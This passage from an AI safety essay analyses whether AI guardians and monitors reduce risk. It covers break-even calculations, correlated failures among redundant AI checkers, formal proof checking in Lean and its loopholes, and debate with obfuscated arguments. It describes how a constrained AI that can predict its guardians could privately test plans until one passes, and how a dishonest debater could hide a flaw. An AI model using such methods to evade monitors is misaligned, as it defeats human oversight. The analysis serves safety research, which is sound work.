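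He applied this to all three of his examples. If an overseer goes wrong, people lose the warning it was supposed to give. If a debate goes wrong, they can't rely on the debaters to expose the problem. And if an AI helps to build a misaligned successor, he argued, people will have no way to tell, because anyone with a better test for misalignment would already have used it on the first AI. One reader pointed out that the first AI might be aligned but incompetent and its successor competent but misaligned, in which case a test could pass the first and fail the second.

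The weak point in Wentworth's argument is the step from an unnoticed error to a disaster. A disaster requires the guardian and the constrained AI to fail at the same time, unless the guardian is powerful enough to cause one by itself. An engineer in the thread argued that a guardian with a narrow enough job makes the system one-fault tolerant, meaning that it survives any single failure. Wentworth's conclusion follows only if the guardian is dangerous in its own right or the two failures tend to happen together.

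### A guardian that can only bite

The reader who proposed the shut-off guardian wanted to make the guardian itself harmless. The reader compared this to cutting off Godzilla's limbs and tying him to Mega-Godzilla with his jaws around the larger monster's neck, so that he can only bite down. If this guardian misses a constrained AI that has gone rogue, people are "no worse off" than if they had never installed it, since their other precautions will work or fail regardless. If it works, they have stopped a dangerous AI and can try to find out what went wrong with it. The reader would have each guardian report a level of worry between 0 and 1. A machine would then switch off the constrained AI if one guardian's level passed a high threshold or several guardians' levels passed a lower one.

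Someone else asked more simply why having Godzilla fight Mega-Godzilla wasn't better than leaving Mega-Godzilla unchallenged. Wentworth answered, "Because Tokyo still gets destroyed." He thought people were comparing an unopposed Mega-Godzilla with a fight that goes as planned, when they should consider the realistic case in which the plan fails.

A reader replied that the scheme might not fail, so the average outcome may be better with Godzilla than without him even if the worst case is just as bad. Comparing average outcomes is the right approach, but the reply doesn't show that the average is better with Godzilla. Wentworth made a more useful objection elsewhere in the thread, that extra safeguards reduce the chance of total failure only if they are "guaranteed to not increase the chance of failure".

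### A break-even calculation

Suppose the constrained AI would cause a disaster with probability *p* if nobody watched it. The guardian catches a share *c* of those cases in time. It also causes a disaster of its own with probability *h*, whatever the constrained AI does. With the guardian in place, the total risk is

$$p(1-c)+h\,\bigl(1-p(1-c)\bigr)$$

and this is lower than *p* only if

$$pc>h\,\bigl(1-p(1-c)\bigr)$$

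The left side is the risk the guardian removes, and the right side is the risk it adds, excluding cases where the constrained AI would have evaded the guardian and caused a disaster anyway.

| Risk from the constrained AI alone (*p*) | Share the guardian catches (*c*) | Risk left if the guardian is harmless | Guardian stops helping when *h* reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 8% | 13% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 2.4% |
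| 2% | 60% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 60% | 36% | 84% |

Both sides of the thread can state their position in these terms. If *p* is 20 per cent and *c* is 60 per cent, the guardian could have almost a 13 per cent chance of causing a disaster itself and still be worth adding. The reader's shut-off guardian is meant to bring *h* close to zero, where any *c* above zero lowers the risk. Wentworth expects *c* to be small when it matters, because something unforeseen will have gone wrong. If *c* is small, even a small *h* can make the guardian not worth adding.

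If the guardian is as likely to cause a disaster as the AI it constrains, so that *h* = *p*, adding it raises the risk unless it catches every case. The guardian alone brings as much risk as the original AI did, and any case it misses adds to that. Wentworth's joke describes this situation, and he is right about it. A guardian with broad powers, trained in the same way as the AI it watches, might well be that dangerous.

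Someone who thinks the constrained AI is 90 per cent likely to cause a disaster, as in the last line of the table, should welcome almost any guardian if that AI will be built regardless. But even a harmless guardian leaves a 36 per cent risk, which is too high to accept if the AI doesn't have to be built. Wentworth's answer, "Tokyo still gets destroyed", is therefore a reason not to build the constrained AI, but it doesn't address whether adding a guardian lowers the risk once somebody has built it.

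A shut-off guardian's *h* is small but not zero. A false alarm could do harm where switching off the constrained AI is unsafe, and the added complexity that worried Wentworth also counts towards *h*.

The risk also depends on what developers do after the guardian shuts an AI down. If they keep training replacements with the same *p* of 20 per cent until the guardian lets one through, the risk is about 9 per cent instead of 8, because some of the replacements are dangerous and escape notice. That is still much lower than the 20 per cent risk without a guardian. But the reader who proposed the shut-off guardian saw that repeated shutdowns might teach the constrained AI to avoid detection. If every AI that the guardian caught came back with the same aims and hid them better, the risk would return to 20 per cent. The reader still thought this better than having no guardian, since otherwise the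 first AI to go rogue might kill everyone.

### False confidence

The calculation so far holds *p* fixed, but developers choose which AI to run, and they may choose a more dangerous one because they have a guardian. If the guardian catches 60 per cent of cases, running an AI with a *p* of 50 per cent leaves a risk of 20 per cent, the same as running their original AI without a guardian. In that case even a completely harmless guardian doesn't reduce the risk, and a still more dangerous AI would leave people worse off than the original AI alone.

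In general, the developers lose the whole benefit once *p* grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*). If the guardian catches 10 per cent of cases, *p* needs to rise by only about 11 per cent to cancel the benefit. If it catches 90 per cent, *p* would have to rise tenfold, which is impossible if it starts at 20 per cent.

Taking more risk because of better protection can be reasonable. Drivers go faster on roads with crash barriers, and they may be right to. Developers who accept a 5 per cent risk and know that their guardian catches 60 per cent of cases can run an AI with a *p* of 12.5 per cent. But if they overestimate the guardian and believe it catches 90 per cent, they will run an AI with a *p* of 50 per cent, thinking the risk is still 5 per cent when it is actually 20 per cent.

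The reader who proposed the shut-off guardian called this a "second-order risk" and treated it as a separate matter. It is separate from how the guardian works, but developers still need to consider it when deciding whether to build one. They are also quite likely to get *c* wrong, because measuring it directly would require a collection of capable AIs that were really trying to cause disasters, and developers have only simulations and weaker models.

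Another reader distrusted added safety systems in general. This reader preferred a nuclear reactor whose reaction depends on the water to one with a backup that shuts it down when the water pumps stop. The first design lowers *p* itself, so nobody has to estimate how often a backup will work.

### Several guardians

If one guardian misses too much, people can add more. An engineer in the thread illustrated the benefit with two imaginary AIs, Foo, which does the work, and Bar, which detects when Foo has failed. Adding Bar means the system fails only when both AIs fail, instead of whenever Foo does. To get the chance of that, the engineer multiplied the two failure rates, so if each AI fails 10 per cent of the time, the system would fail 1 per cent of the time.

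The engineer added that the two failures might be related. The chance that both fail is the chance that Foo fails multiplied by the chance that Bar fails *given that Foo has failed*, and that second probability may be much higher than Bar's usual failure rate.

The same caution applies to guardians that back one another up. Take three guardians, each of which misses 10 per cent of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same case 0.1 per cent of the time. But suppose a shared cause, such as a flaw in the data that trained them all, makes all three fail in 5 per cent of cases. Each guardian then misses about 5.3 per cent of the remaining cases on its own account, which brings its total back to 10 per cent. The chance that all three miss is

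$$0.05+0.95\times 0.053^3\approx 0.0501$$

Testing the guardians one at a time would show no difference, yet the group misses fifty times as many cases as the independent calculation predicts. This is *correlated failure*, in which safeguards fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. One guardian misses 10 per cent of cases and three miss 5 per cent, but even a thousand with the same flaw would still miss 5 per cent.

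The reader who wanted a shut-off guardian hoped to use hundreds or thousands of safeguards, many of which might work only in a small fraction of cases. If each of a hundred independent safeguards caught 5 per cent of dangerous cases, together they would miss only 0.6 per cent. Wentworth replied that the failures of many trained networks would be "extremely highly correlated", even if no AI deceived anyone. If the constrained AI began to think in a new way, for example because it had started to reason about how to reach goals, all the safeguards trained on its earlier thinking could fail together.

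This objection doesn't undermine the reader's practical suggestion, which is to ask what a new safeguard might catch that the existing ones don't. That is easier to answer than the hard question of how likely a safeguard is to miss a rogue AI. It is also the right test, because a safeguard's value depends on catching cases that all the others miss.

People must also decide how many guardians have to object to stop the constrained AI. Suppose each of three independent guardians misses 10 per cent of dangerous cases and wrongly objects to 5 per cent of safe ones. If one objection is enough, the group misses 0.1 per cent of dangerous cases but stops 14 per cent of safe ones. If two must agree, false alarms drop to 0.7 per cent and misses rise to 2.8 per cent. A company that loses money on every false alarm will be tempted to require two objections.

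### The engineers' case and its limits

The engineers in the thread had good reasons to be optimistic about redundancy. Examples include error-correcting memory, watchdogs and RAID, which stores data across several disks so that the system can rebuild the contents of one that fails. A reader who worked for a company that sells RAID systems wrote that each generation of storage technology uses hardware with *higher* error rates, because engineers have become so good at correcting the errors.

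The reader explained that engineers assess this by combining how often a component fails, how long the system takes to recover, and how many failures it can survive at once. In the simplest case, the system keeps a copy of everything on each of two disks. If each disk fails on average once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years), one of the two fails about every 50,000 hours. If replacing it takes ten hours, the other disk has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in that time. The pair therefore loses data about once in 57,000 years.

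Safety-critical systems also use voting. Three or more computers run the same program on the same inputs, and the system acts only if they agree. If one disagrees, the system restarts it or goes into a safe state. The former Google engineer explained that groups of ordinary, fairly unreliable machines can check one another with algorithms that provably give the right answer, as long as a large enough majority has not failed at once "in a weirdly coordinated way". But the engineer conceded that components below some minimum reliability cannot support such a system, and that nobody gets it right the first time, because there are always failure modes the designers hadn't thought of. Google can learn from a crashed server, but Wentworth worries about cases in which people don't get a second attempt.

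The strongest reply to the engineers came from a reader who accepted all their examples but argued that they work because hardware mostly fails at random and independently. This is only roughly true even of disks, since disks from one batch tend to fail together and rebuilding a lost disk strains the others. If one failure in a hundred also caused the second disk to fail, the pair in the example would lose data about once in 570 years instead of once in 57,000.

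An opponent changes the problem much more. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a message to detect accidental damage. A random error will almost never leave the checksum correct, but someone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new one. Detecting deliberate changes takes a cryptographic signature. Voting similarly assumes that the voters are honest machines that occasionally break. Once failures are neither random nor independent, the reader concluded, the problem is one of security rather than safety engineering. An AI with harmful aims will look for the combination of events that engineers judged nearly impossible when they multiplied the probabilities.

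Together, the three independent guardians described earlier miss one dangerous plan in a thousand, so a constrained AI that tries a dangerous plan at random has a 99.9 per cent chance of being caught. But if the AI can predict how the guardians will respond, it can test plans privately and carry out only one that will pass. Although the guardians are just as accurate and their misses are still independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding such a plan after considering 1,000, and a chance of over 99 per cent after considering 5,000.

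How much a guardian helps against a capable opponent therefore depends largely on whether the opponent can predict it. Being able to think of thousands of plans is of almost no benefit to an AI that must try them for real and that people switch off at the first alarm. But an AI that has a copy of the guardian, or is nearly a copy itself, gets the full benefit because it can test its plans on that copy before acting.

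### Independent programmers make the same mistakes

Adding a backup program may not make software much more reliable, even without an opponent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* contrasts software with hardware, where parts wear out independently and spares therefore add a lot of reliability. Programs fail because of design mistakes, so spare programs may not help as much. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to solve this with N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. The method relied on the teams making different mistakes.

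In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this by having 27 students at two universities each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million test cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that they had good reason to trust.

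Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the faults could not be explained by the programmers having had the same teacher.

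Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. The programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, but the angle may be 0 or 180 degrees depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. The student with the most experience of such systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

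Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In 1986 the researchers had concluded that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, and that engineers might need more versions to make up for this. They had tested one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, and did not claim that the method never works. They also noted, referring to hardware, that redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components that can fail. Wentworth later made the same point about AI safeguards.

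Developers cannot easily confirm by testing that AI guardians fail independently. To be 95 per cent confident that three guardians jointly miss fewer than one dangerous case in a thousand, a developer would have to run about 3,000 realistic dangerous cases without all three missing the same one. A target ten times stricter would require ten times as many cases. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability people demand of life-critical software.

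### Why failures coincide

Programmers can work in complete isolation and still fail together, because some inputs are hard for everybody. Eckhardt and Lee turned this explanation into a mathematical model, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to an AI that writes software and another that checks it. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the builder makes a certain kind of mistake on task *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker then misses it. The chance that a mistake gets past both, averaged over all tasks, is

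$$P_{\text{escape}}=\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t]+\operatorname{Cov}(b,t)$$

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates, which is the engineer's answer for Foo and Bar. The covariance measures whether the two AIs tend to fail on the same tasks.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and neither AI ever fails on them, while on the hard half each fails 20 per cent of the time. Each AI then fails on 10 per cent of tasks overall, and multiplying the averages gives a joint failure rate of 1 per cent. The real rate is 2 per cent, because both AIs fail only on the hard half. If the two AIs found *different* halves hard, they would never fail together. Littlewood and Miller extended the model and showed that versions written by deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than independence would predict.

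Ghanem proposes measuring the pair rather than making assumptions about it. Testers plant flaws and compare how often the checker misses those with how often it misses the builder's. In the example with a shared hard half, the checker misses 10 per cent of flaws in general and 20 per cent of the builder's, a ratio of 2. In the break-even model, *c* is therefore 80 per cent, although an ordinary test of the checker would have suggested 90.

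Buying the checker from a different company makes it only partly independent of the AI it checks. According to Ghanem, models from different vendors usually still share much of the public text and code they learned from. They may also use the same tools and work from the same written specification, and if the specification is wrong, both will follow it. A mathematical proof or a conventional program that scans for known faults has different weaknesses from a language model, but helps only with the kinds of fault it covers. A reader of *Godzilla Strategies* made a similar point about shared origins with an example from film lore, in which people had to build Mechagodzilla, their robot defender, around a Godzilla skeleton, and as a result both monsters turned against humanity.

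### Do AI programmers fail independently?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of students. Each of 23 language models attempted the original anti-missile specification in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced programs that passed the entry tests. On a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from a single error in geometry. The programs were supposed to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but the faulty ones computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

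Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful, and for engineering purposes it is. But if the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the average group would have failed less than once in the million tests. Voting limited the damage from a single bad program, since the worst program failed 10,469 times alone and the worst group failed only 419 times. It could not correct the few hundred cases that many of the programs got wrong together.

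Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader study, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs brought 44 per cent of the benefit it would have brought if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, it brought 24 per cent. The overall fraction hardly changed between groups of three and groups of five. Failures were more correlated on unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of what the problem allowed, than on ordinary ones.

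Both details weaken the case for guardians. Developers need a guardian most in unusual situations, and Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt, for example by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference to which tests a model failed. Telling a second copy of the constrained AI to act as a strict safety inspector would therefore probably leave it with the same blind spots.

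The best results came from pairing AI-written programs with human-written ones. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, studied pairs of programs in which the system fails only if both programs do, which is closer to a guardian than majority voting is. They used three programming problems, programs from 14 language models, and thousands of programs that people had written before such models existed. On one problem, among programs that failed about once in 100,000 tests, a pair of AI programs failed 119 times less often than a single program, a pair of human programs 212 times less often, and a mixed pair 407 times less often. If the programs in a pair had failed independently, the pair would have failed 100,000 times less often. On another problem, some mixed pairs did even better than independence would predict,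 meaning that each program was less likely to fail on tests where the other failed. Almeida and colleagues warn that estimates at such low failure rates can depend heavily on a single remaining fault.

This is a reason to keep people or conventional software among the safeguards even if they perform worse on average than the AI guardian. Doing so helps much less when people cannot understand the constrained AI's work, which is the case Wentworth had in mind.

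### AI judges favour models that err as they do

Programs are easy to test, but a guardian will more often have to judge answers and plans. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two public collections of multiple-choice questions. In the first, which covered 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, which covered 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

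Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges and counted an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. This method overrates models weaker than the judge, because any mistakes they share with it count as right. It underrates stronger models, because their correct answers count as wrong whenever the judge's answer is wrong. A guardian AI that compares answers with its own would therefore be least reliable when the AI it constrains is the more capable of the two.

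Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that decide for themselves whether a written answer is correct. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward two models for both being good. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance alone. The measure therefore takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

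$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

If those two models were in fact both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, *κ* would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this standard formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions, without giving the judges an answer key. In one example, a large model from the Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the exam, with 51 per cent to the small Qwen model's 41. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. After adjusting for the models'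 actual accuracy, the researchers still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between the judges' marks and the similarity of mistakes.

Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that errors became more alike as capability increased, even between models from different developers. This trend would be a problem for AI guardians, because people will rely on them more as AI becomes harder to check. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the lenient marking. Testing that would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do so. The models they studied also date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than those of late 2026.

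Newer work suggests that developers can reduce the problem somewhat by choosing models carefully. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink pairs of answers together, since texts that share patterns compress better as a pair. To remove the effect of length and of the mix of characters, they shuffled every answer and subtracted what the shuffled texts predicted. Models that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten tests they tried, although the relationship was modest. Once they held the measure fixed, it made no difference whether the models' answers differed in meaning.

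They then picked groups of five models that differed as much as possible on the measure and had them vote. These groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups chosen at random. A developer can use the method on any model whose output is available, without needing questions with known answers. But a 10% reduction is small compared with the fiftyfold gap between independent and correlated guardians in the earlier example.

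All these experiments measured unintentional mistakes on exams and programming problems, not how often two guardians overlook the same attempt at sabotage. Failures to notice sabotage could be less correlated than those mistakes if developers train guardians on different warning signs, or much more correlated if the constrained AI looks for weaknesses that the guardians share.

### Sufficiently many Godzillas

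In August 2022, two months after Wentworth's essay, a LessWrong user asked whether people might be safer with many Godzillas. If an AI had some chance of turning out aligned even though nobody knew how to ensure it, then developers who created many different AIs at once might get a few aligned ones. The aligned AIs would work toward the same goal, while the others would have different goals and might obstruct one another. The user asked readers to rank four situations in which all the AIs were equally capable: a single AI with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, and groups of 10, 100 and 10,000 AIs of which exactly a tenth were aligned.

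One reply questioned what the 10 per cent meant. Many people who give such a figure think there is a 10 per cent chance that current methods produce aligned AIs, in which case all of them will be aligned, and a 90 per cent chance that none will be. They are uncertain about the methods, rather than expecting one AI in ten to be aligned, and building more AIs doesn't change whether the methods work.

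Another reader preferred the single AI, arguing that any group would contain monsters, and gave it nearly a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome and the groups almost none. A third reader expected a war between aligned and unaligned AIs, in which the unaligned ones might torture people to blackmail the others.

These answers depend on two separate questions: whether alignment is a property of each AI or of the method that produced them all, and whether one aligned AI is enough to protect people or one unaligned AI is enough to destroy them. For ten AIs that each have a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance of a good outcome is:

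| | Each AI's alignment is independent | All are aligned or none are |
|---|---|---|
| One aligned AI is enough to protect people | 65% | 10% |
| One unaligned AI is enough to destroy them | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

If the AIs are all aligned or all unaligned, adding more makes no difference. If each AI's alignment is independent of the others', adding more could greatly lower or raise the risk. Even if the unaligned AIs never cooperate against people, the case for using many AIs as safeguards depends on both this independence and defenders having the advantage.

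The evidence on shared errors makes independence doubtful but doesn't rule it out, because models can make the same mistakes in geometry and still have different aims. Leading developers train their models on much of the same text with broadly similar methods, and a flaw in those methods would probably affect most of the resulting models. To get closer to one aligned AI in ten, developers would have to vary their methods. They would also need a way to tell which of the ten to trust.

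## Checking the guardian's answers instead of trusting it

People might not have to know which AI to trust if they could check each one's output. Drexler introduced a January 2025 essay in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, by asking how people can trust entities smarter than themselves, and answered, "We don't have to." This reply contradicts the third premise of the displacement argument, that people cannot check the guardian. It works only where checking an answer takes less ability than producing it.

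People can easily overestimate how often checking an answer is easier than producing it. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that engineers take years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while a visitor can quickly tell whether the site works. But the visitor sees only that the photos load, and would not notice if the site were leaking passwords.

### Proofs that a small program can check

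Checking is most reliable in mathematics. A proof written out in full is a list of steps, each of which applies a fixed rule of logic to earlier ones. People and AIs write such proofs in a programming language called Lean. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them breaks a rule. The kernel applies the same checks whether a mathematician, an honest AI or a dishonest one wrote the proof.

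On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the proof passed a check in Lean, a proof checker. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the smallest number of edges that is always enough to get from any corner to any other, so a cube has a diameter of 3. Hirsch asked whether a polytope with *n* sides in *d* dimensions always has a diameter of at most *n* − *d*, which for the cube is 6 − 3 = 3. In 2010 Francisco Santos found an exception, with a diameter of 1.05(*n* − *d*), but the diameter might still have been limited by some polynomial in *n* and *d*. The AI described a family of polytopes whose diameters outgrow every such polynomial.

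Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that people tried to settle the conjecture in an open online collaboration he ran in 2010, without success. No one could check the new answer by following edges, either. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that an AI told her the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. She works on this kind of problem, and wrote that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

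Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, far more than anyone could read carefully.

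### What people still have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

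That slip is harmless because nobody could prove the false version. A misstatement that is easy to prove is worse. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote one for Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The misleading version requires only that the sum of two primes minus the target equals zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 and 3 work for a target of 20 because 6 − 20 counts as 0. Six separate kernel checks accepted the proof. Of the 999,998 even targets that Karazoupis tested, only 6 is actually the sum of 3 and 3.

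An expert can spot either trick in a few lines of code, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what the proof establishes, and nobody is known to have checked the hardest of them. The label "comes with Lean code" can also mislead. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

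A related but less serious mismatch can arise between a formal proof and the written proof that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not follow the written one. Readers who want to learn from the written proof should therefore be careful, but the formal theorem stands, and anyone who needs only the theorem can ignore the written proof.

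The kernel is a program too, and it can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) released an urgent fix for a bug that let a malicious program pass off a proof of any statement, including a contradiction. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels, as Lean's creator describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Under heavy human supervision, Anthropic's Claude models wrote one of these kernels and a proof that its rules can never lead to a contradiction. A developer then used AI to translate this kernel into a second programming language, so that a fault in one language's tools would be unlikely to affect both versions.

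In this case, an AI built a guardian for the work of other AIs, and people did not have to accept it without proof. They still have to trust the older official kernel, which checked Claude's proof and had needed repairs that summer. But the arrangement's safety does not depend on Claude's aims, and the remaining risk is confined to a few programs that many people inspect and try to break.

### From theorems to safe behaviour

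A developer who wanted the same assurance about an AI's behaviour would need to state "this system is safe" as a theorem. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a general way to do this, called "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is correct.

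Suppose an AI writes a program to control the gates of a dam, along with a proof that the program is safe. In the world model, rain raises the reservoir by at most 3 centimetres an hour, and open gates lower it by 5. The specification is that the water must never rise above 100 centimetres. The program checks the level every hour and opens the gates if it is at 95 or above. If the level is below 95, it will be below 98 an hour later. If it is between 95 and 100, the gates are open and it will fall by at least 2. A reservoir that starts below 100 therefore stays below 100. An engineer can check this proof without knowing anything about the AI.

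The main objection is that both the model and the specification must be right. If a storm raises the water by 8 centimetres an hour, the reservoir overflows despite the proof. Opening the gates may also flood a village downstream without breaking the specification, which covers only the reservoir. Engineers can allow for heavier storms and add a rule about the river, but only if they anticipate these dangers, and each addition makes the proof harder and may rule out useful behaviour.

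This happens even with ordinary software, whose surroundings are far simpler than a river valley. The blog post *who watches the watchers* describes an automated search for faults in lean-zip, a program for compressed files that its makers had proved correct in Lean. The search found two faults. One was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed was correct. The other let a specially crafted file make the program fail, which no specification had ruled out.

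The reader of *Godzilla Strategies* who proposed the shut-off guardian wanted some safeguards to be ordinary programs that an AI writes together with proofs that they work, but thought people were unlikely to have formal proofs of the safety properties they really want. Some useful properties are easy to state, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory or that a robot arm never enters a marked area. The property "this plan will not harm people" would require a model that includes people, and a definition of harm of the kind that Bengio and colleagues could not supply for Scientist AI. An AI could draft both, but people would have to check the draft, and they could not confirm any of it by proof. If defining some mathematical groups took 5,600 lines, this draft would probably be far longer.

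### How debate makes checking cheaper

People often have to judge claims that nobody can turn into theorems. In debate, a second AI looks for the weak point in the first one's answer and shows it to the judge. Suppose that two AIs have added up the same list of 1,024 numbers. One gives the total as 51,207 and the other as 51,200. The judge has no time to add the list, and so proceeds as follows:

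1. Each AI states a subtotal for the first 512 numbers and another for the last 512. The judge confirms that each AI's subtotals add up to its total.
2. Because the totals differ, the AIs must disagree about at least one half. Here both give 25,300 for the first half, but one gives 25,907 for the second half and the other 25,900.
3. They split the disputed half into two groups of 256 and repeat the procedure.
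4. After ten rounds a single number is in dispute. One AI gives it as 58 and the other as 51, and the judge looks it up in the list.

The judge does 20 small additions and looks up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions. A list of a billion numbers would take only 30 rounds. The judge doesn't need to know in advance which AI is honest, because an honest AI can always steer the dispute towards a false number that the dishonest AI has to defend and the judge can look up.

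Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, introduced the method and used a similar halving argument for counting prime numbers. They compared debate with a class of mathematical games. Let *q* be a question, let *x*₀, *x*₁ and so on be the statements the two AIs make in turn, and let *H* be the rule by which the judge decides. The first AI can always win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

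In words, the first AI has an opening statement that leaves it with an answer to any reply from its opponent, and so on until the judge finds in its favour. If the formula stopped after *x*₀, it would describe the class NP, where one AI shows the judge evidence. The "for every" that follows lets debate handle claims such as "this plan has no harmful consequences". The judge does not have to check every consequence, because the opponent has a reason to name the worst one.

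Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, debate lets a suitable judge with modest computing power settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. But the theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy. Their practical case depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can test.

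### When nobody can find the flaw

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Beth Barnes described this problem, called *obfuscated arguments*, in 2020 after it arose in debate experiments. Suppose that Alice, a dishonest AI, claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible smaller factors into four ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of the four claims is false. To win, he has to find out which one, but that means factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. Alice can make this argument without knowing the factors herself.

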